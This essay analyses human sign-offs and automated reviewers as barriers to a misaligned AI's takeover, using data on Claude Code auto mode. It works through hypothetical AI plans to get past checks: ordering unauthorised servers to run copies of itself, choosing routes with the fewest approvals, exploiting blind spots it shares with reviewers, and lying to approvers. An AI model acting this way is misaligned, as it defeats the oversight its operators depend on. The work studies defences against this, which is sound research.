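# Human approval steps as incidental barriers to AI takeover, and how automation is removing them

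## What approval steps are and why an AI takeover might have to pass them

An approval step, or sign-off, is a point in a process where the action cannot go ahead until a named person agrees. Organisations have many of them, even for ordinary purchases. Suppose an engineer at a mid-sized manufacturer requests a $40,000 test instrument. A line manager confirms that the team needs it, and whoever holds the department's budget agrees to the spending. A buyer in the purchasing department picks a supplier and issues the order. When the delivery arrives, someone in the warehouse confirms that it contains the right instrument. An accounts clerk checks the invoice against the order and the delivery note and enters the payment, and a finance manager releases it at the bank. Six people besides the engineer have to agree before any money moves, though a small firm might need only two.

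Auditors call this arrangement separation of duties, which means splitting a process so that no one person can start, approve and complete it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, gives it a separate heading in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*. Sign-offs have ordinary purposes. They guard against theft and mistakes by employees, and they make someone accountable for the decision. The latest revision of the GAO standard (2025) adds requirements on fraud, improper payments and information security.

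Approval steps might also obstruct an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over society against the will of the people in it. An AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, could file the engineer's request or handle the invoice. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI takeover separately from takeover by the humans who control the most powerful AI. This distinction matters below because some of the best arguments on the subject concern human plotters.

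A misaligned AI starts with whatever access its operators gave it. Getting more usually means getting something that people now obtain by asking other people: a bigger budget, more computing capacity, materials from a supplier, a change to software that thousands of machines run. If the system goes through the normal channels, it meets the same six people as the engineer. (It might find a route with no sign-off on it, in which case sign-offs do nothing.)

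The six might deter a takeover attempt even if they never see a suspicious request. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts an AI system as seeking takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. Carlsmith also assumes that the choice is rational, so the system must see at least some realistic chance of success. The possibility of refusal lowers that chance and so gives the system less reason to try. The size of the effect depends on how often approvers refuse and how independent their refusals are.

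### Barriers that people built for something else

In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), the legal scholar Harry Surden distinguishes explicit constraints from latent ones. A fence is an explicit constraint because its owner put it up to keep people out. A latent constraint is a difficulty that arises from the state of technology and happens to make some conduct too laborious to be widespread. Gathering scattered records about a stranger used to take so much searching that hardly anyone did it, and society relied on that labour to protect anonymity much as it relies on law. Policymakers easily overlook such protections, and a new technology can remove them suddenly.

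The US Supreme Court considered an example in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days, collecting more than 2,000 pages of location data. Justice Alito wrote that the same surveillance by traditional means would have required a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft. Justice Sotomayor wrote that cheap tracking evades "the ordinary checks that constrain abusive law enforcement practices", namely limited police resources and community hostility. Limited police budgets had therefore protected privacy, although no one had set them for that purpose.

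A sign-off fits both of Surden's classes because it is a deliberate barrier to fraud and an incidental barrier to an AI takeover. An incidental barrier is an obstacle that somebody set up, or that existed, for some other reason.

A finance director deciding whether to automate invoice approval will compare the clerk's salary with the fraud and error the clerk prevents, but won't consider the risk of AI takeover. A long series of such decisions, each sensible on its own terms, can therefore remove the barrier that human approval steps pose to a takeover.

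If nobody designed an approval step to guard against a threat, probably nobody has tested it against that threat either, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on it. A clerk who knows what a duplicate invoice looks like would probably not, on most days, notice anything odd about a correct, fully documented order that served some larger plan.

### Inefficiency as protection

A small literature, which began with computers, argues that a slower system can be a better one. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) collects cases in which engineers made a system slower on purpose. Its main example is IEX, a stock exchange that delays every trading message by 350 microseconds by sending it through 38 miles of fibre-optic cable, coiled in a box the size of a shoebox. IEX added the delay to stop high-frequency traders from using their position in the network to get ahead of other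 people's trades.

They define a desirably inefficient system as one that spends more time, energy or space than it needs to on a *basic* problem in order to solve a related *enhanced* problem, for which defining success takes human judgement or values. For example, delivering an email is a basic problem because software can check whether every bit arrived, while blocking spam is an enhanced problem because someone has to decide what spam is. Ordinary trade-offs, such as a large car burning more fuel because it carries more cargo, do not qualify.

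An economist will object that the coil of cable isn't inefficient, since it solves the enhanced problem efficiently. Ohm and Frankle expect this objection and mostly grant it, but they still call the design inefficient because it looks wasteful to anyone considering only the basic problem. An approval step looks wasteful in the same way to a manager who measures how fast purchases go through.

The best of these designs barely inconvenience honest users. On the iPhones that Ohm and Frankle describe, the first four wrong passcodes cause no delay, the fifth causes a one-minute delay, and the ninth causes a one-hour delay. An owner who mistypes the passcode a few times barely notices, while a thief who has to guess makes very little progress. Designers can also adjust these delays, which is harder to do with the delays a tired reviewer causes.

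The definition covers only digital systems, so approval by a person falls outside it. Speed bumps and stop signs count as precursors. The engineers in these cases also knew what they were slowing down and why, whereas nobody set up invoice approval to slow down an AI system. Ohm and Frankle do discuss Surden's accidental barriers, however, and propose that when technology removes one, a regulator can require a deliberate delay in its place. For facial recognition, they suggest making users wait several minutes for an answer, so that a predator could not learn a child's name while the child walks past.

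Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, extended this idea from computer systems to institutions in *Levels of Friction* (2025). The essay ranks activities by how much friction they involve, from automatic, through legal but annoying, to physically impossible. Its first principle is that friction is bad by default, and much of the rest argues for removing it from housing, energy and drug development. It makes an exception for "load bearing" friction, which other arrangements depend on. Shops can offer generous refunds because returning things is enough of a nuisance that most people who do it have a genuine reason. Courts can handle their caseload because suing is slow and expensive. When AI makes such an activity nearly effortless, the arrangements that depended on the effort can break. Mowshowitz thinks this has already happened to job applications in software, where AI-assisted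 applications flood the public portals and applying through them no longer works.

The evidence consists of examples without measurements, and the most convincing ones show that vastly more people do something when it becomes easier. This applies only partly to AI takeover. Annoyance deters people who would act if the task were slightly less tiresome, but there is little reason to expect a form to deter an AI agent, which can fill in the fortieth field as readily as the first. A sign-off might still stop the agent if it requires another person's judgement or causes a delay long enough for someone to notice a problem. If so, a company could drop much of its paperwork and lose very little of this protection, provided it kept the person who can refuse approval.

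### Why power has needed other people

Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. This is a stronger reason than friction to think approval steps could hinder an AI takeover.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and a workforce to keep the economy going, which spreads power through society. Sufficiently capable AI would remove that need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that others later deploy, including in the military. Or a handful of people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and develop weapons. After such a coup,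 strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing, because AI could do the strikers' work. Forethought noted in April 2025 that all of this required AI far more capable than anything then available.

The plotters in the report are human, and it treats misaligned AI mainly as a complication. A leader might stage a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, then hold power until those systems take it.

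Much of this still applies to an AI attempting a takeover. The task requires cooperation no matter who attempts it, and at the start a misaligned AI would probably need more of it than a general would, because a general has rank, a reputation and legal authority to give orders, while an AI system has only the permissions somebody granted it. Each time an organisation hands a person's job to AI, it removes someone who could have refused to cooperate.

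An AI that replaces a human approver may or may not go along with a plot. In Forethought's worst cases, an entire AI workforce answers to one leader or derives from a few compromised systems. Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several providers and to let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup, which applies separation of duties to a whole state.

The comparison between soldiers and clerks has a weakness, though. Mass refusal is a defence against coups because participants can tell that they are in one. A soldier ordered to occupy parliament knows what the order means, but in most approval steps the approver sees only a small, innocent-looking part of what is going on, such as a single invoice.

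*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control without any AI system seeking power. It argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because of explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need human labour and thought to run, so they have to keep people reasonably well supplied and willing. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work, income will no longer go mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to represent its citizens. Competition is enough to cause this, because companies that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to those that do not.

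Kulveit and colleagues help explain how sign-offs disappear. Approvers are only some of the people an institution needs, and the pressure they describe removes approvers along with everyone else. A misaligned AI could benefit from this without doing anything. The remedy does not transfer so easily, because the implicit protection they describe comes from people being indispensable, not from anyone inspecting individual transactions. A country could keep a human signature on every invoice and still drift in the way they fear if the signatories were the only people left with work to do.

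### The view that no one will have to force anything

An AI system may never have to get past human approval steps if people remove them first. Duncan Sabien argues this in *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from around mid-2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants AI developers to stop before their systems become too powerful to control. He expects humans to "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically", because AI systems work and make money. On this view, the first system powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably already be running much of the economy, since companies connect the best available system to everything they can.

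Sabien illustrates the pressure to remove human review with two investment firms that use equally good AI to choose trades. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows the recommendations blindly. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more money.

It is harder to take control back from AI than to hand it over. If AI helps a hospital save two hundred lives a week instead of one hundred, removing it looks like killing a hundred patients a week. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute, but after an outcry it settled for a voluntary dimming of lights. Sabien takes this as a sign that a proposal to switch off AI would also meet resistance. That may be right, but legislatures do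 sometimes restore controls at considerable cost, as the US Congress did with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

Sabien's argument is compatible with the claim that sign-offs obstruct a takeover, but it implies that they will be gone by the time a takeover is possible. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, and about whether all sign-offs disappear at the same speed, which so far they have not. A misaligned AI that became dangerous while people still approved payments and laboratory orders would have to get past those people, but one that appeared a few years later might not have to.

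The example of the two firms is also limited evidence. Sabien calls it a very simple toy example, and it assumes that the AI is already reliable and that a firm checking every decision would lose a lot of money in missed trades. Most companies would not check every decision. The example leaves out a firm that lets small trades through and has a person review the few that are large enough to ruin it.

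## How sign-offs stop or slow an unauthorised plan

Suppose an AI agent handles purchasing for a company and requests forty servers that nobody asked for, planning to run copies of itself on them. A manager must approve the request, which can hinder the plan in five ways. The manager may refuse, or may take two days to approve it. The manager also now knows about the servers and may mention them to a colleague who wonders what they are for. The approval leaves a record that an auditor can find months later. Finally, the agent may foresee these obstacles and decide not to make the request.

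A sign-off can have some of these effects without the others. A manager who approves everything unread catches nothing but still takes time and leaves a signature on file. A witness helps only if there is someone to tell. The *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) counts a second person in a critical area as a way to detect an insider only if that person can reliably raise the alarm. Records work more slowly. *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries* (Sicherhan) models how likely periodic checks such as inventories are to reveal a theft of nuclear material after it happens, allowing for a thief who tries to cover it up. Late discovery can help people recover stolen goods, but it is little use against an action nobody can undo.

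### The chance of passing several checks

The catch rate of a check, d, is the share of harmful requests that it stops. If a plan has to pass k checks, and each works independently of the others, the chance that it passes them all is

(1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₖ).

The rates in the following examples are illustrative. If five human approvers review each request, and each independently catches 15 per cent of the harmful ones, together they stop about 56 per cent, because 0.85⁵, or about 44 per cent, get past all five.

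Each extra approver adds less than the one before. The first of the five adds 15 percentage points to the chance of catching the plan, and the fifth adds about 8. Doubling the number of approvers to ten raises the total chance from 56 to 80 per cent, while doubling the catch rate of the original five raises it to 83 per cent. CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024) similarly finds that if all the tools for detecting intruders in a computer network are equally good, the benefit of one more shrinks rapidly as their number grows, which favours improving the existing tools.

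If five automated reviewers that each catch 90 per cent of harmful plans replace the five people, and they work independently, one harmful plan in 100,000 gets through. But the reviewers may share a blind spot, so that a plan that falls into it passes all five. If a harmful plan has probability b of falling into the blind spot, its chance of getting through is about b, because the reviewers stop nearly every other plan. The five inattentive people do better once b exceeds 0.44.

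For the requests used to measure the 90 per cent catch rate, b, the chance that a request falls in a blind spot all the reviewers share, can be at most a tenth, because each reviewer missed only a tenth of them. But a misaligned AI chooses its plan. If it knows the reviewers' weaknesses, perhaps because it runs on the same model as they do, it can pick a plan from that tenth, and b for that plan could approach 1 without any change in the measured catch rate. Catch rates from ordinary testing are therefore much better evidence of how well reviewers stop mistakes and careless attackers than of how well they would stop this kind of opponent.

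Human approvers share blind spots too. The six approvers of the $40,000 instrument see much the same paperwork, and the later ones know that the earlier ones agreed. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a plan looks fine to every human approver, the five people let through 55 per cent of plans instead of 44, and the automated reviewers do worse only if b exceeds 0.55. Collusion, which is associated with larger losses in company fraud, also violates the assumption that approvers decide independently.

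Gaps in monitoring can also let misaligned AI become more common. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a population of AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share x of resources to humans, and misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if σq is less than x, because the expected penalty is smaller than their gain from not sharing.

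If the monitors come from the AI population, detection weakens as misaligned variants spread. Mohseni sets q = q₀(1 − z), where q₀ is the detection rate when every monitor is aligned and z is the misaligned share of the population. This gives a tipping point at z = 1 − x/(σq₀). Misaligned variants die out below it and take over above it. With illustrative values of x = 0.3, σ = 1 and q₀ = 0.9, the tipping point is two-thirds of the population. If q₀ is 0.5, the tipping point falls to 40 per cent.

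Mohseni concludes that monitors should come from outside the population they watch. The result depends on assuming that misaligned monitors detect nothing. This is pessimistic, since two misaligned systems might have opposed aims and report each other, but the advice still seems right. A human approver is an outsider, and a model from a different developer may be one too, to the extent that its weaknesses differ from those of the models it monitors.

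This all concerns a single attempt, but software can try again with little effort. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) points out that if each of N independent actions has a probability p of causing an irreversible loss, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If checks let through 1 per cent of harmful requests, an agent that makes a hundred independent requests has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. But if the first refusal leads someone to investigate and switch off the agent, its overall chance of success stays at about 1 per cent, however many attempts it had planned. A check that only returns an error message provides little of this benefit.

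### Why more checkers can mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. One of the new guards might be working for an attacker. Guards who know others are also on watch might be less careful, which Sagan calls social shirking. And an organisation that feels better protected might take more risks.

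Shirking is the most relevant of these to sign-offs. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's illustration, in which a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are 84 per cent effective. Five guards, each 15 per cent effective, reach only 56 per cent together, which is worse than one guard. With six guards, the total is zero. On these numbers, a company that requires five signatures on an invoice could catch fewer improper invoices than a company with one clerk who knows that nobody else will check.

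Bunn shows that the result depends heavily on how each new guard is assumed to affect everyone's effectiveness. If each one instead multiplies it by 0.85, the combined effectiveness of five guards reaches about 92 per cent and declines only slowly as more are added. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100 per cent and stays there for any plausible number of guards. No public data showed which curve was right. Bunn also notes that a larger force can require two people for any critical task, which protects against a traitor. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms: a traitor or other common failure can make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking makes this worse.

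When a request needs every approver's sign-off, one corrupt approver cannot get an unauthorised plan through alone, because any of the others can still refuse it. Where any one of ten managers can approve a request alone, however, each extra manager is another person who could approve the plan.

### The easiest route

A plan usually has more than one route. Suppose an AI could get the servers either by buying them, which takes five sign-offs, or by renting them, which takes three. Each approver again has a 15 per cent chance of catching the plan. An AI that knows how many sign-offs each route takes will rent, and the chance that someone catches the plan is then 39 per cent.

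If the company then cuts the rental route to one sign-off, the average number of sign-offs falls only from four to three, but the chance of catching the plan falls from 39 to 15 per cent. Removing two sign-offs from the buying route instead would also lower the average to three, but leave the chance at 39 per cent. The number of approvals an organisation has kept is therefore a poor measure of its protection.

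Engineers who protect nuclear plants judge a site by its critical path, which Whitehead and colleagues define as the route on which guards are least likely to interrupt an intruder. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption*, a training tool, searches a site plan for such routes. As an example of unbalanced protection, its manual describes an expensive vault door in a wall that hand tools could penetrate in seconds. The manual also notes that an insider may start at any point along a path. An AI agent working inside a company is an insider in this sense, and its accounts and permissions may already put it past several sign-offs.

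The argument is weaker if the AI doesn't know which route is easiest. If it chose between buying and renting at random, cutting the rental route to one sign-off would lower the chance of catching it from 47 to 35 per cent, a smaller drop than if it knew which was easier. There may also be routes that nobody has listed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking one essential step reduces the risk from that pathway, but that any claim about overall risk must also consider the alternatives and the weaknesses the barriers share.

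In the Sandia manual, Whitehead and colleagues advise against removing a feature that protects against one threat just because it is more than another threat requires. This rule applies directly to sign-offs introduced to prevent fraud. A second signature on equipment rentals may be more than is needed to prevent theft and still be the only obstacle on the easiest route to something worse.

### Why delay helps only after detection

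A sign-off that takes a week looks like an obstacle, but physical security engineers would give that week no credit unless somebody had already noticed the problem. Their reasoning comes from EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), a method that Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed in the 1970s and that runs on a pocket calculator. Garcia (2007), in *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a textbook for security engineers, gives it an appendix. For a site with one sensor, the chance that guards interrupt an intruder is

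P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(communication) × P(guards arrive in time).

The last term is the probability that the intruder still needs more time to finish than the guards need to arrive. When there are several sensors, the method multiplies the chance that each one raises the first alarm by the chance that guards who set out then arrive in time, and adds up the results.

*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) works through an example in which a saboteur climbs a fence, crosses a yard and breaks through two locked doors to reach a vital component. The guards need about four minutes to respond, and an alarm has a 90 per cent chance of reaching them.

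| Sensor | Chance of detection | Minutes the saboteur still needs | Chance that guards arrive in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera over the yard | 30% | 7.6 | almost 100% |
| Outer door | 97% | 3.6 | 13% |
| Inner door | 97% | 0.1 | almost 0% |

At least one alarm reaches the guards in about 99 per cent of attempts, but the guards interrupt only 35 per cent. The sensor on the inner door is excellent but doesn't help them interrupt an attempt, because by then the saboteur is six seconds from the target. Raising the camera's detection rate from 30 to 80 per cent increases the share of attempts interrupted to 75 per cent. Cutting the response time to two minutes with the original sensors increases it to 91 per cent.

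A refused sign-off is simpler than this, since the action stops there and no guards have to respond. EASI better describes what happens when the approver agrees and somebody has doubts later. Suppose the servers ship three days after approval and cancelling an order takes two. An approver who has second thoughts that evening can still stop the delivery. If an accountant notices only when the invoice arrives, the servers have already shipped, though someone can still unplug them. The week the request spent unopened in the manager's inbox made no difference in either case. A company that wants a delay to protect it should put the delay between approval and shipment, and make sure people with doubts know whom to call.

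A long wait for approval gives unrelated checks, such as a monthly budget review, time to happen before the plan goes ahead. It might also remove the motive for some plans. In an essay on AI power-seeking, Carlsmith observes that a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to acquire extra computing power, even if that would help. If approval took a week, an AI that cares only about what happens before such a task ends would gain nothing from the extra computing power, whether or not anyone noticed its request.

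Shu and Wei try to measure obstacles of this kind with "deployment friction", the cost of carrying out a decision divided by the cost of making it. They expect AI to lower this ratio, but AI also makes decisions cheaper, which raises it. If an analyst's decision costs $100 and carrying it out costs $50, friction is 0.5. If AI cuts those costs to $1 and $25, friction rises to 25, even though the whole process now costs $26 instead of $150. The total cost, or just the cost of carrying out the decision, would be a better measure.

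The paper's main theorem is that humans stay in control if AI systems have no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources and strictly limited power to expand themselves, which is close to true by definition. The paper also gives a more useful warning that a person who merely approves a machine's proposals under time pressure keeps little real control.

### Deterrence

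Security engineers mostly leave deterrence out of their calculations. Whitehead and colleagues call it impossible, or at least extremely difficult, to measure, and warn that a lack of attacks on a site doesn't prove it deterred anyone. Purvis (2013) writes in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* that Garcia's approach also gives deterrence little value. Deterrence deserves more attention in the case of AI, because the argument that a misaligned AI would seek power rests on the assumption that the AI weighs the likely results of its actions.

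*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* breaks that choice into five factors. They are how satisfied the AI is with its best peaceful alternative, how much it values having taken over, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it thinks success is, and how much it dislikes failure. Let N be the value to the AI of the peaceful alternative, F the value of failure, and S the value of success after subtracting its dislike of the means. A rational AI makes the attempt only if its chance of success exceeds

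(N − F) / (S − F).

With illustrative values of S = 100, N = 50 and F = 0, the AI needs better than even odds to attempt the plan. If nothing else could go wrong, three sign-offs, each with a 15 per cent chance of stopping the plan, would leave it a 61 per cent chance of success, and it would go ahead. Five would leave it 44 per cent, so the two extra approvers would deter the attempt without seeing anything suspicious.

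The result is very sensitive to N. If the AI values the peaceful alternative at only 5, any chance of success above 5 per cent is enough for it to try, and deterring it would take nineteen such approvers. One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* guessed that the relevant AI systems would value their peaceful alternatives at very close to zero. How much the AI would lose by failing matters in the same way. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month whatever it does has little to lose by trying. Deterrence would therefore work best on systems with moderate aims and worst on those with the least stake in the existing order.

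A sign-off can also deter an AI that is reluctant to lie. To get the servers approved, it would probably have to lie to a manager. Training might leave an AI willing to stretch the permissions it already has but reluctant to lie to a person who asks what the servers are for. Carlsmith argues that such inhibitions matter little when an AI has many easy paths to power, since it can choose one that avoids what it is reluctant to do. They matter more when there are few paths and all of them require someone's approval. Carlsmith calls shaping an AI's choices "option control" and shaping its motives "motivation control", and notes that societies use both to prevent crime, by making theft difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

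A sign-off deters an AI only as far as the AI expects it to catch the plan, and that expectation may differ from the true catch rate. A check the AI has never heard of cannot deter it, and a manager it has watched approve five hundred requests in a row probably can't either.

### An AI capable enough to ignore approvers

A sufficiently capable AI might persuade any approver, or find a way to do without approval altogether. Carlsmith shows how much the classic argument for AI takeover depends on this kind of assumption. The argument supposes a system that can take over very easily, by a very wide variety of routes. Such a system has no need to fear failure and can work around its inhibitions, so even a slight preference for power is enough to motivate it. Sign-offs offer almost no protection against a system like this, and the arithmetic above doesn't change that.

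Unlike bypassing sign-offs, persuading approvers weakens the protection gradually, by lowering each approver's chance of catching an unauthorised plan. If persuasion cuts that chance from 15 to 5 per cent, five approvers still catch 23 per cent of plans. A long campaign that needed a hundred separate approvals would fail 63 per cent of the time even if each approver had only a 1 per cent chance of catching it. In CNA's model of cyber combat, repeated checks similarly end an intrusion very quickly unless intruders are several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than defenders are at detecting them.

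Bypassing sign-offs is the more serious problem, because an AI needs only one route that doesn't require one. If a company has created that route by automating the approval, the AI doesn't need superhuman ability to use it.

Sign-offs could therefore matter for AI systems in a middle range of capability, where a system is capable enough to be dangerous but still needs people's approval. The range begins when a system can plan over many steps, carry out the plan and recognise what additional power would do for it. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of these conditions. The range ends when a system can obtain money, computing capacity and materials without anyone's agreement, or can get that agreement almost every time it asks.

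Nobody knows how wide the range of capability is in which approvers could stop an AI, or how quickly AI will pass through it. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent system could gain an overwhelming advantage, especially if progress is fast, but expects less capable systems to do useful work on the alignment problem before then, which makes their incentives important too. The top of the range also depends on people's choices, because each time an organisation removes the last sign-off on a route to takeover, an AI needs less ability to do without human agreement, and the range narrows.

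## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Some of the best evidence on how well people check an AI agent's requests comes from programming. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and change software on a developer's computer. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The agent can read the relevant files freely, but in Manual mode it must show the developer each exact edit and wait for approval before making it, then do the same for the command that reruns the test. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends this mode for sensitive work. The same prompt also keeps the agent from acting without approval on anything else the developer's account can reach, which may include a company's servers and its customers' data.

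Other agents ask for permission less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode run commands in a sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to the rest of the machine, and interrupt the developer only when the agent needs to go outside it. Devin asks for approval of a plan at the start and of the finished change at the end.

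### How developers switch the prompts off

A developer who tires of the prompts can write an allow-rule, which lets Claude Code run a certain kind of command without asking. Clicking "don't ask again" on a prompt does much the same. Both are standing authorisations, meaning permission given once that covers the agent's later actions. Bypass mode turns off nearly every prompt and safety check, and Anthropic advises using it only on isolated machines.

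Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Some 62 per cent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which left hardly any approval steps to automate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had written similarly broad rules for Codex.

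Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a rate of 93 per cent in March. Anthropic takes these rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up and nearly all are fine. The rates are weaker evidence of fatigue than they seem, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

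Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. They evidently read plans more closely than commands, but they may not have seen any danger in a plan they reject. The option that rejects a plan is labelled "No, keep planning", and a developer who prefers another design will choose it.

Some prompts are hard to judge even for an attentive reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that the approval step contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (at least six reports involved both). A prompt usually shows a command without its effect on the user's files, so a developer who agrees to run a script also agrees to whatever the script contains. The sample includes only things that went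 wrong, so it can't show how often approval works.

Vendors can weaken an approval step too. *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026) describes a 1 July release in which the agent, after asking the user how to proceed, continued on its own if no answer came within 60 seconds. Anthropic made the timer opt-in in version 2.1.200. The timer applied to questions about direction, not to requests for permission to run a command. A permission prompt with the same timer would no longer be an approval step, because the command would run even if the user was away.

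### How auto mode works

In auto mode, most permission prompts go to an automated reviewer instead of the developer. The reviewer is a second AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions.

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, except broad ones that would let the riskiest commands skip review. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a particular set of tests, still apply. Claude Code then allows most file reading and most edits inside the project without review, since reading changes nothing and the developer can inspect and undo edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands, network requests and tasks the agent hands to other agents, go to the reviewer.

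The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It leaves out the results because an outsider may have planted instructions in a file or web page, an attack known as prompt injection. A separate filter also looks for these attacks. When Anthropic restored both the explanations and the results, the reviewer became worse at spotting agents that exceeded their instructions. The drawback of omitting them is that the reviewer sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail in a command or made it up.

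At launch, the review had two stages. A quick check, with an instruction to err towards blocking, either allowed an action or flagged it. If it flagged the action, the model reasoned through the case and made a final decision. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the second stage cut that to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases of an agent going too far, the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a developer who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

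Auto mode's default rules block mass deletion of stored data, sending sensitive data to outsiders, releasing software to live systems and granting new permissions, among many other things. A user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous. Several rules block steps that would be useful in an AI takeover: loosening the agent's own permissions, switching off logging, altering the record of its own session, or starting another agent that runs without approval or a sandbox. These rules make auto mode a more deliberate barrier than an invoice clerk. Anthropic lists a misaligned model among the dangers it considered, but wrote in March that it did not see this in practice and had tuned the reviewer to catch overeager help and honest mistakes.

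When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way to do the job, and the developer gets a notification. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the developer has to answer permission prompts again. Auto mode resumes when the developer approves the next prompt. In March, Anthropic's design ended an unattended run that reached either limit, because nobody was there to answer prompts. Under Anthropic's current documentation, the agent keeps working and only the blocked action fails.

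Auto mode went from an experiment to the normal setting in about seven months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan. It reached the Pro plan in May, and Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms in early June (Anthropic, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would expand beyond Claude Code the following week and become the default in most Claude apps.

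Auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and cloud provider. Organisations with settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode. So do unattended runs, where an action that needs approval fails unless someone has authorised it in advance. Any developer can switch back to Manual mode, and a company's administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone.

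### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for making auto mode the default is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, paid through a research vendor, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

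The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, which is close to the 15 per cent used in the examples above. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the rest of the table can be calculated from that.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
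| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Between them they caught 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, so adding a tester to auto mode would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

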